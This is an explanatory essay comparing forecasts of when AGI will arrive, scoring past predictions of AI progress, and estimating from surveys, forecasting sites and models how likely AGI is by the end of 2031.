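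Company leaders also commit money, and Sarma and colleagues include capital investment among the inputs with real predictive value because it reflects "informed bets by actors with skin in the game". But these investments aren't necessarily bets on AGI. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital says an AI data centre takes roughly two years to build, so a company that orders one now is betting on demand from late 2028. Coding agents well short of AGI could create enough demand to make the investment profitable.

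There is also reason to discount company leaders' forecasts, because an early date helps a company raise money and recruit researchers who want to be there when AGI is built. At Stanford, Hassabis called some of his peers "way too certain" and suggested that some of their messaging had ulterior motives such as "raising money". He has similar interests. 澎湃新闻 links his October forecast partly to Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he runs, which raised $2.1 billion in May.

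Early dates can also serve a political purpose. Hassabis told Axios that he had used "a little bit provocative" terms partly to make governments and economists prepare, so his wording is a poor guide to how confident he is, though he may believe all of it. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports his July forecast and his plan for a regulator, and notes that Amodei wants an agency that can block unsafe models. Both proposals sound more urgent if AGI is three years away than if it is twenty.

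How much a remark should change a forecast depends on how much more likely the speaker is to make it if AGI is near than if it isn't. A forecaster can divide the probability of the remark if AGI is near by its probability if AGI isn't near, then multiply her odds by the result. Suppose she gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by some date, or odds of 1 to 4. If a company head would say "three years" 90% of the time when AGI is near and 80% of the time when it isn't, hearing him say it should raise her estimate only to 22%. If he would say it only 45% of the time when AGI isn't near, her estimate should rise to 33%.

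She then reads that his company is spending heavily on data centres. If she treats this as separate, equally strong evidence, her estimate rises from 33% to 50%. But if investors funded the spending because they believed his forecast, she has counted his opinion twice and should have stayed at 33%. The reasoning becomes fully circular when he cites the spending as proof that serious people share his view. The spending counts as separate evidence only to the extent that the investors checked the case for themselves, though it could still bring AGI closer by buying compute. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

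### Warnings from inside the industry

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, employees of frontier companies asked for tools to pace automated AI research. Its 1,386 signatories include Amodei, Sutskever, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. They warn that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. The statement seems to go against the signatories' own interests, and courts tend to give extra weight to statements of that kind.

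A real slowdown would cost these companies a lot of money, but signing the statement does them little harm. Signers call for tools that would make a slowdown possible, without committing anyone to use them. Any limits would presumably apply to competitors too. Warning that a product may soon be too powerful to control can also attract investors, so signing isn't clearly against a chief executive's interests.

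The motive is weaker for the hundreds of ordinary employees who signed, although many of them probably own shares. Some of their comments are also hard to explain as salesmanship. Matthew Rahtz, a research engineer at Google, writes that the recent pace has been "a shock" even after three years of evaluating AI capabilities. Stephanie Chan, a Google scientist, says she keeps being surprised however often she updates her predictions. Progress has been faster than these insiders expected, whether they had privately expected less than their companies advertised or had believed the advertising and found it too cautious.

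However, the signatories chose themselves, and many more employees of the same companies did not sign. The statement gives no date for AGI. It says that leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", an earlier milestone. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, goes further in his comment, saying that frontier laboratories are "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, but he doesn't say how close. The statement is good evidence that many insiders take rapid acceleration seriously, but it gives a forecaster little help in choosing between 2028 and 2035.

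### Averages of thousands of predictions

Some websites average all the AGI predictions they can find. The research firm AIMultiple, for example, has advertised an analysis of 8,590 predictions. Most of the entries in any list that long have to come from surveys or forecasting sites, because few named people have published a date. The 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI alone had 3,868 respondents. Adding the seven people in the table above to those respondents would hardly change the average, because they would make up less than 0.2% of the total.

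A list of only named people overrepresents those who talk to reporters most often. Hassabis, for example, could appear seven times. The midpoints of his ranges from 2025, May 2026 and October 2026 average to late 2030, more than a year after the latest date in his current range. A list meant to show what he thinks now should leave out the two older forecasts.

An average of these forecasts combines different kinds of statement. Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, which was the early end of a range, but a list would probably record 2026 alongside other people's medians. Journalists are also more likely to report "three years" than "I don't know", so people without a firm view rarely appear in these lists.

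## How past forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet check most forecasts of AGI. A researcher who gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving by 2047 would not be wrong if it arrived in 2030, or if it still hadn't arrived in 2046. Even the arrival of AGI would be little evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, because it happens only once. To check a forecaster's 70% forecasts, someone has to collect many of them and see whether about seven in ten came true. As Sarma and colleagues point out, AGI forecasters have no such record, and most older predictions were informal remarks about a vague target.

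Some AGI forecasts named dates that have already passed, and nearly everyone would agree that those forecasts failed. But until AGI exists, only early dates can turn out wrong, so the record favours people who gave late dates, whether or not they had good reasons. It is fairer to compare forecasts of nearer milestones, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue by a certain date.

### Todd's scoring

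In October, Todd scored 18 months of such forecasts, including his own, and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated progress, though only slightly. What they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

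The table gives an example for each group. The experts' and the public's forecasts come from the first LEAP report, by Murphy and colleagues.

| Group | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| The public | 50% on FrontierMath by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI experts | 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
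| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Company leaders | Various events within six months | Six to 18 months |

Todd was more bullish than most about FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, but his forecast was still only a third of the actual score. He had expected a score of 97% in 2030, which AI reached more than three years early. Only 23% of LEAP's experts had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030.

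When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in late 2024, the best models scored 2%. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay by a mathematician who later joined the project, the feeling was that they wouldn't pass 5% for years. OpenAI's o3 scored 24% that December, which, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, already beat the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before o3. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, which is a reason for some caution about OpenAI's early scores.

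Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also misread low scores. If a model goes from 2% to 4% in six months, it is tempting to add two points every six months and expect 10% after two years. But if the score doubles each time, it reaches 32%. (The doubling has to stop somewhere, since no score can exceed 100%.)

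Progress also exceeded forecasts on other measures, though by less. Most LEAP forecasters expected agents to reach an 80% time horizon of about three hours by the end of 2026, but agents reached it in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which seems on track. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%.

Todd and most others were right about one important forecast, that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by 2026. This does little to show whose view of AGI is better, because people who expect AGI in 2029 and people who expect it in 2060 mostly agreed on that forecast.

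Todd's list of underestimates also seems to be weaker evidence than its length suggests. Most of them reflect the faster trend since 2024, so they aren't a dozen separate mistakes. He also scored the forecasts in October, when he could already tell if a forecast for December was too slow, but not yet if it was too fast. For example, his own forecast of $225 billion in annual revenue for frontier companies may prove too high, but it still had two months to run. The misses on FrontierMath are far too large to be explained by this timing.

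An earlier test also found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress. By mid-2025, 38 questions from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. But both groups underestimated how well language models would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that superforecasters underestimated this by more than specialists did. Superforecasters earned their title on geopolitical questions, where expecting little change is often a good starting point, but it has been a poor one for AI.

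### A year of forecasts by people who expected AGI early

Underestimates were less common in a survey of 421 people that the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran for 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
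| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

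The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly because of timing, since people who answered after o3's announcement gave much higher forecasts. For revenue, the survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, partly based on old data, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. But even someone who started from the true figure and expected revenue to triple, at the high end of what respondents assumed, would have forecast $19 billion, which was still too low because revenue grew 4.8-fold. Although respondents had some of the shortest timelines of any group, they expected only half the actual revenue. They also expected the public to worry about technology three times as much as it did.

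### Mathematics

Forecasters did worst on mathematics. In December 2024, ESPAI's respondents expected AI to take about 29 years, until around 2054, to solve a major open problem, but it took 21 months. Todd notes that by October AI had solved hundreds more open problems, so the first was not a fluke.

A year before OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem, LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to solve one or substantially help to. The survey ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely. For 2040, the top quarter gave 81% or more and the bottom quarter gave 30% or less.

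In their written reasons, forecasters who gave high chances pointed to gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad, FrontierMath, and computers' ability to check proofs. Those who gave low chances replied that a gifted teenager can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon using known techniques, whereas people had spent whole careers on the Millennium problems and had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. They thought the rest needed new concepts, which language models could not supply. Todd made a milder version of this mistake, expecting a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea, and gave AI a 7% chance by December 2027.

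Demis Hassabis's forecast was much closer. In January 2025 he said that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, within "a year or year and a half". Reporters later identified it as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's agents, rather than Google DeepMind, solved it about two months after his deadline. Five months after his remark, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, said AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of the problems.

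LEAP's numbers are hard to score, however, because of how long a solution takes to count. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped write the LEAP paper, explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, which can't happen until at least two years after publication. The Institute took seven years to recognize the one earlier solution, of the Poincaré conjecture. Mayland therefore gave only 2% for 2027, then 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

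A solution published in September 2026 can't count before September 2028, so the correct answer for 2027 will be "no". Under a squared-error rule, an expert who said 10% will receive a penalty of 0.01. Someone who foresaw the 2026 solution but didn't read the rules and said 90% will receive a penalty of 0.81. The 2040 question should better show who understood the technology. If the Clay Institute accepts the solution by then, an answer of 81% will be penalized 0.04 and an answer of 30% will be penalized 0.49.

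Forecasters on Metaculus estimated the chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem, a question that doesn't have this kind of deadline problem. In about November 2025, they put it at 38% (isinlor, 2020, *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI*). That was too low, but it was a much smaller error than ESPAI's, and an outcome given a 38% chance shouldn't be very surprising.

### AI 2027

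The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast to have erred in the other direction, by predicting faster progress than occurred. It made unusually specific month-by-month predictions, and two of its authors graded the first batch in February 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They estimated the pace of actual progress on each measure and put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. In July, they raised this estimate to about 75% as more data came in.

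At a pace of 65%, a year's progress in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality. The scenario has AI take over all coding at the start of 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. Counting from April 2025, a 65% pace would put those events in late 2027 and mid-2029, and a 75% pace would put them in summer 2027 and late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, and in February gave a later range, mid-2028 to mid-2030.

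The predictions behind the overall figure varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion, and the company reached a value of $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Todd reports that by September 2026 Anthropic's revenue was about $65 billion a year, far above the $38 billion the scenario predicted for the leading company.

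The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions first, so that subjects with many predictions didn't dominate. Without the grouping, the mean pace was 75% and the median 84%. They were also grading their own work, although publishing 65% as the main result when 84% was available suggests they weren't trying to flatter themselves. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts he looked at. It overestimated the speed of progress, but most of the others underestimated it by a larger margin.

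### One hit in five

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website by AI Forecast Ledger, checks the "loudest public predictions about AI" against dated evidence. By 4 September it had settled five of the 11 predictions it logs, and four of those five had missed.

| Prediction | Person | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning outperforms radiologists | Geoffrey Hinton | 2021 | Missed |
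| AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2025 | Hit |
| AI writes 90% of code | Dario Amodei | 2025 | Missed |
| AI is smarter than any human | Elon Musk | 2025 | Missed |
| AI agents join the workforce | Sam Altman | 2025 | Missed |

All three company leaders on the list were wrong. The correct forecast came from Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades. The leaders' errors are compatible with Todd's finding that leaders had been only slightly too optimistic.

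Todd and the Ledger reach different results partly because they treat missed deadlines differently. Suppose a company head makes ten predictions for six months ahead, and they come true after seven to 18 months. By Todd's standard his dates were somewhat too early, but by the Ledger's all ten predictions failed. Pass-or-fail grading treats a one-month delay the same as a thirty-year delay, which makes sense if someone has to act by the deadline but doesn't help measure how fast AI is moving.

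How the predictions were selected explains more. The predictions that get the most attention tend to be the boldest, and "smarter than any human by the end of 2025" got attention because few people believed it. Predictions with short deadlines are also settled first, so in the early years of any such list, a disproportionate share of the settled predictions are ones that allowed too little time. Hassabis's forecast of AGI in five to ten years is also on the list and remains open. Todd looked mostly at benchmarks and revenue, where progress has been fastest and nobody disputes the numbers.

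Five settled predictions is also a very small sample. Even if they were a random sample of all prominent predictions, a hit rate of 20% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. If the next prediction to settle were a hit, the rate would rise to 33%. The list in AI Forecast Ledger also changes. It had 12 predictions in mid-August, with one "on track", and 11 three weeks later, with three on track.

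Scores also depend on the grader's judgment. The Ledger counts Altman's prediction about agents as a miss, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought their own statement that AIs in 2025 "function more like employees" was fairly accurate. Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The Ledger graded him on employment, and the number of American radiologists rose 17% between 2014 and 2023. That increase is good evidence against his advice to stop training radiologists, but weaker evidence about what the software could do, since hospitals may keep radiologists for other reasons.

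Forecasts by loud sceptics have probably been no more accurate. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checks the record of a widely quoted critic of the industry. Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, but its revenue grew 22% the following year, to $201 billion. This example has little to do with AGI, but it shows why nobody should judge either side by its most quotable member.

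If Todd's rule for leaders held over longer periods, what they forecast would take one to three times as long as they say. Hassabis's two to three years from October would become two to nine years, which puts the date between late 2028 and late 2035. The end of 2031 is near the middle of that range. However, nobody has tested the rule over periods that long.

### Seventy years of predictions

Early forecasts of human-level AI were too optimistic by decades. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, 29 years late. In 1996 a program settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, though mathematicians may differ over how important that was. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able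 to do any work "a man can do" within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2015), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for a pattern in 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Sarma and colleagues report that Armstrong and Sotala found experts' forecasts "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions".

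Twenty years is a convenient distance for an AGI forecast. It is near enough to interest an audience, but far enough away that nobody will ask which current project will get there, and the forecaster will probably have retired by then. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a similar rule of thumb, named after Charles Platt, that AI is always about thirty years away. Someone who always says "in twenty years" will eventually be right, even without any knowledge of when AGI will arrive.

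Alexander found signs of the same habit in ESPAI. In 2016 researchers gave dates for 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay or folding laundry. When he scored them in 2023, six had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. The 2022 respondents, asked the same questions, gave dates that were too late for all nine of the milestones that AI had reached. ChatGPT reached five of them within three months of the survey, though researchers had expected those to take four to ten years. The typical date had moved three years later in the six years between surveys, so many respondents may have been repeating a familiar number of years instead of estimating a date.

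The count of nine milestones reached early and none late is a little unfair to the 2022 panel, because none of its median dates had passed by 2023, so no milestone could yet have been late. But the panel also gave future dates for some milestones that AI had already reached, including a poker victory from 2019. Researchers evidently weren't keeping up with results outside their own specialties.

Recent AGI forecasts don't closely fit the old pattern. If people were simply predicting AGI the same number of years away each time, their dates would move a year later every year. Instead, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023, and Hassabis's estimate has fallen from as much as ten years to three. The shorter waits might reflect real progress or the excitement around it. The results of milestone forecasts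 suggest real progress, since even excited forecasters mostly underestimated what AI would achieve.

### From milestones to AGI

In the rough test that the AI Digest survey allows, forecasters' accuracy on milestones gives little help in choosing whose date for AGI to adopt. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. Most of that group still expected HLMI by 2040, so the survey doesn't show how someone with a date of 2080 would have done.

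The two groups could do equally well because they may disagree more about what a benchmark score means than about what it will be. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median date was about 2031, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Erdil could predict every score correctly and still keep his date if he thinks most of the work remains even when scores are high.

In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert expected agents to manage eight-hour software tasks in 2030, about four years away, and AGI in 2050. Suppose agents reach that first milestone in spring 2027, after one year instead of four. An expert who still thinks AGI will come twenty years after the milestone should move her date to 2047. An expert who concludes that she has been overestimating every wait by a factor of four should cut the twenty years to five and expect AGI in 2032. The early milestone alone doesn't show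 which correction is right.

A missed forecast should change an expert's AGI date most when it contradicts her reason for that date. An expert who expected AGI in 2050 because she thought language models could never produce a new idea in mathematics should move her date a long way after the Navier–Stokes solution. An expert who chose 2050 because robots are clumsy, or because models don't learn on the job, has learned much less from that solution. She could test her view better by forecasting scores on the Remote Labor Index, or how well an agent does a job after six months in it, and then checking the results.

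## The chance each source gives to AGI by the end of 2031

This section compares forecasts by the chance each implies of AGI by 31 December 2031. Their headline dates are not directly comparable, because some are conditional and others, such as Demis Hassabis's "two to three years", have no probability attached.

### Where a straight line is enough

If a forecast gives a probability P₁ at a date t₁ before the end of 2031 and P₂ at a date t₂ after it, the simplest estimate lies on a straight line between them:

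P = P₁ + (P₂ − P₁) × (T − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

In this section, "by" a given year means by the end of that year. 80,000 Hours reports that in February 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. The end of 2031 is halfway between those dates, so linear interpolation gives a chance of about 38%.

In the second half of 2026, Metaculus showed earlier dates. The end of 2031 is 1.15 years after the new median, and the 75th percentile is 5.9 years after it. Linear interpolation gives a 55% chance of AGI by the end of 2031 (50 + 25 × 1.15 / 5.9). The exact day of this forecast is uncertain, and it may not reflect September's results in mathematics.

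| Date of forecast | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance | Chance by end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 | 55% |
| October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 | 42% |
| February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 | Not given | 38% |
| Second half of 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 | 55% |

The February 2025 dates come from Metaculus' question page, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), and the October 2025 dates come from a related page by Anthony (2020). The chance fell for a year and then returned to its starting level.

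The 2023 ESPAI gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and a straight line between those points gives 18% by the end of 2031. The published curve is a better guide than a straight line, and Adamczewski marks 20% on it at 2031. The curve for full automation of labour doesn't reach 10% until 2037, and a straight line to that point from zero at the time of the survey gives about 6% in 2031. The curves from the December 2024 round, if available, would be better to use because they are 14 months newer.

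### LEAP's early tail

Estimating the chance of AGI by the end of 2031 from LEAP takes two steps. The Forecasting Research Institute gives a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, all assuming AGI arrives before 2100. A forecaster first has to multiply these figures by the experts' 80% chance that it does. Because all three dates come after 2031, she then has to choose a curve and extend it back to that year.

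A lognormal curve is a common choice for waiting times. It is a bell curve in the logarithm of the wait, t:

P(t) = 0.8 × Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Counting from 1 May 2026, the middle of the survey period, the three waits are 13.67, 24.67 and 39.67 years, and their natural logarithms are 2.62, 3.21 and 3.68. The mean of the logarithms, μ, is 3.17. The quartiles of a standard bell curve are 1.349 apart, so σ is (3.68 − 2.62) / 1.349, or 0.79. The end of 2031 is 5.67 years after 1 May 2026. The logarithm of 5.67 is 1.74, which is 1.81 standard deviations below the mean. Φ(−1.81) is 3.5%, and 80% of that is about 3%. The same spread around the superforecasters' median of 2047 gives about 4%.

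The 3% depends heavily on the choice of curve. A Weibull curve, which engineers use to model how long machine parts last, fits the same three dates and gives 6%. A straight line from zero on the day of the survey gives 8%. The published dates can't support an estimate much more precise than "under 10%".

Multiplying the medians is also an approximation. Suppose three experts give AGI an 80%, 30% and 90% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 10%, 25% and 60% chance of arriving by 2039. The medians are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. But the experts' overall chances for 2039 are 8%, 7.5% and 54%, with a median of 8%. Measuring the error for LEAP would require the individual answers. In the same survey, experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would at least match that of agriculture, so the average expert may well be less doubtful about AGI than LEAP's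 medians suggest.

### Forecasts that give only a floor

In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist by the end of 2027, so their chance for the end of 2031 must be at least that high. Since August, they have also assumed that progress will be as fast as is technically feasible, which other groups do not assume in their forecasts.

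The August forecasts also imply an upper limit on one author's estimate at the time. Brendan Halstead gave an automated coder a 60% chance by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, which linear interpolation puts at 68% by the end of 2031. AGI is a later milestone, so his estimate for AGI by that date must have been lower.

In 2025, Hassabis said there was "maybe 50% chance" of AGI within five to ten years. If he meant 50% by the end of 2035, and the chance rises in a straight line from zero in mid-2025, it reaches about 31% by the end of 2031. If he meant 50% by 2030, the chance by the end of 2031 is more than 50%.

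The best-known statements by Dario Amodei and Yann LeCun give no probability. Amodei's "as early as 2026" could mean a 10% chance or a 60% chance. Sarma and colleagues quote LeCun as saying in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. His April 2026 lecture implies a very low chance by the end of 2031, but he didn't say how low. Mowshowitz gives a rough probability, somewhat under 50%, but it is for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, not AGI by the end of 2031.

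### The figures together

The table also includes Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an especially strong record, and attendees at the Summit on Existential Security. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2023 Samotsvety gave AGI about a 28% chance by 2030. It infers that the chance rises by three points a year, which gives 31% for 2031. The summit attendees gave median dates of 2030 for a 25% chance and 2033 for a 50% chance, and a straight line between the two gives 33% for 2031.

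| Source | Group | Date asked | Definition | Chance by end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | Experts | April–May 2026 | Outperforms top-tenth professionals in every desk job, at a limited price; most of the panel agrees | 3% (up to 8% with other curves) |
| LEAP | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | As above | 4% |
| ESPAI | AI researchers | October 2023 | Every occupation | 6% |
| ESPAI | AI researchers | October 2023 | Every task | 20% |
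| Samotsvety | Selected forecasters | 2023 | Metaculus checklist | 31% |
| Summit on Existential Security | AI safety leaders | February 2026 | More than 90% of roles, including physical ones | 33% |
| Hassabis | One company leader | 2025 | All human cognitive abilities | 31% to over 50% |
| Metaculus | Site users | Second half of 2026 | Checklist, including a robot task | 55% |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | At least 35–65%, without a slowdown |

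### Where the gap comes from

The highest AI Futures figure is 62 percentage points above the figure from LEAP's experts. A chain of comparisons between sources gives only a rough breakdown of this gap, because the sources don't always differ in just one respect.

| Step | Change in the chance | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Definition: allow five years for LEAP's panel to agree that AGI exists | 3% to 12% | 9 |
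| Group: move from LEAP's experts to the summit's attendees | 12% to 33% | 21 |
| Date: add the rise on Metaculus after February 2026 | 33% to 50% | 17 |
| Method: move to the highest AI Futures figure | 50% to 65% | 15 |

The five-year delay is an assumption. If experts expect their colleagues to take that long, their forecast of a vote by the end of 2036 is also their forecast of a capable system by the end of 2031. The lognormal curve puts that chance at 12%. With a two-year delay, the definition accounts for 3 points instead of 9. Definitions can matter more than this. Metaculus also has a question on "weakly general" AI, which sets an easier test, and its users gave that a 75% chance by November 2029. The easier test therefore adds at least 20 points to the chance by the end of 2031, comparing forecasts from the same site at the same time.

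The 21 points attributed to the group also include any remaining differences in definition, such as the physical work that only the summit's definition covers. A second comparison gives a similar difference of about 19 points. In July 2023 the Metaculus median was October 2031, so its users gave about a 50% chance by the end of 2031, while Samotsvety gave 31% on the same checklist. However, LEAP's experts and superforecasters differ by only one point. The differences between groups seem to depend more on interest in AI than on expertise in it.

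The date estimate assumes that the summit's attendees would have changed their minds as much as Metaculus users did. It also doesn't account for METR's later report on Anthropic, and nobody knows how much that report would change the LEAP panel's forecasts.

Most of the last step could come from the assumption of no slowdown. If there is a one in five chance of a slowdown long enough to delay AGI past 2031, a forecast of 65% falls by 13 points to 52%. The rest would come from the forecasters' model and judgment. Because 65% is a minimum for 2031, the last step is actually larger, but the published range isn't enough to calculate by how much.

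Estimates also vary with method within a single survey. When ESPAI asked for the chance of HLMI by fixed years, the median answer for October 2033 was 10%. When it asked for the years by which HLMI would reach fixed probabilities, a line between the median answers gives 23% for the same date. Taking the average of the fixed-years answers instead of the median raises 10% to 18%. Some of ESPAI's answers also conflict with each other. According to 80,000 Hours, the median respondent gave only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, while the published curve gives a 20% chance that machines could do every task by 2031.

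### Known strengths and faults of each method

In a review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues examined the main methods. The review is not systematic, and language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers then checked and revised. It is still a useful guide to which figures in the table deserve more trust, and for what purposes.

Surveys reach people who know the technology, and large samples show how widely those people disagree. But the respondents have no forecasting record, and framing effects and selection bias can distort the results. These faults don't all bias the estimate in the same direction, so there is no simple way to correct the 20% figure.

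Forecasting sites react faster to news, and Metaculus has a good record on short-term questions. Sarma and colleagues think such sites lean towards early dates, because a question has to be narrower than AGI for anyone to settle it. This criticism fits two of the four Metaculus conditions better than it fits the robot task. In the copy on Longterm Wiki, those two are exam scores, including an average of 90% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge on which several models had passed 86% by 2024. On real-money markets, a wealthy trader with a stake in AI could also move the price of a thinly traded contract to influence opinion.

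Forecasters who use models based on compute have to state their assumptions, which others can then dispute. But small changes in those assumptions can move the date by decades. When Sarma and colleagues examined two of these models, Ajeya Cotra's and Tom Davidson's, nobody had independently replicated either. Extrapolation from benchmarks starts from real measurements, and forecasters can check several trends against one another. It fails if progress suddenly stops or jumps, or if companies train their AI systems specifically to do well on the benchmarks. The AI Futures forecasts combine a model with extrapolation, so they have the faults of both methods.

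### Choosing one number

The average of the table's last column depends on which rows it includes. With AI Futures at 50% and Hassabis left out, it is 25%. Also leaving out LEAP's superforecasters and ESPAI's full automation, so that each survey counts once, raises it to 32%. Neither average is the probability of any event, because the rows describe different events. The forecasts also aren't independent, because forecasters read each other's work and rely on the same benchmarks.

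A reader who needs one number should decide what event she cares about, start from the source with the closest definition, and correct for that source's known faults. Suppose she wants the chance that a company will have AI able to do almost all desk work, whether or not it is on sale. LEAP's definition is close, so she starts from its 3%. She allows two years for the panel to agree. Todd found that experts have recently underestimated the speed of progress, so she guesses that AGI will take half as long as they think. The 5.67 years to the end of 2031 then correspond to 11.33 years on the experts' schedule, or 13.33 with the delay. LEAP's figures give about 20% for that date, autumn 2039, so she takes 20% as her estimate for the end of 2031.

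An AI Futures author whose forecast is in the middle of the range gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If each later year has a 10 to 20% chance of bringing AGI, provided it hasn't already arrived, the total chance by the end of 2031 is 67 to 80%. A one in five chance of a slowdown long enough to delay AGI past 2031 lowers this to between 54 and 64%, or roughly 60%.

Both figures now refer to nearly the same event, and the 40-point gap between them mostly reflects disagreement about whether AI will keep speeding up its own development. Sarma and colleagues advise people to examine the views of technological change behind the forecasts instead of averaging the forecasts. She can do that by weighting each view by the evidence for it rather than the number of surveys that support it. If she thinks the AI Futures view has a one in three chance of being right, her estimate is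 33%, and if she thinks it has a two in three chance, her estimate is 47%. If she can't settle on a weight, "between 20 and 60%" describes her position better than 40% does.
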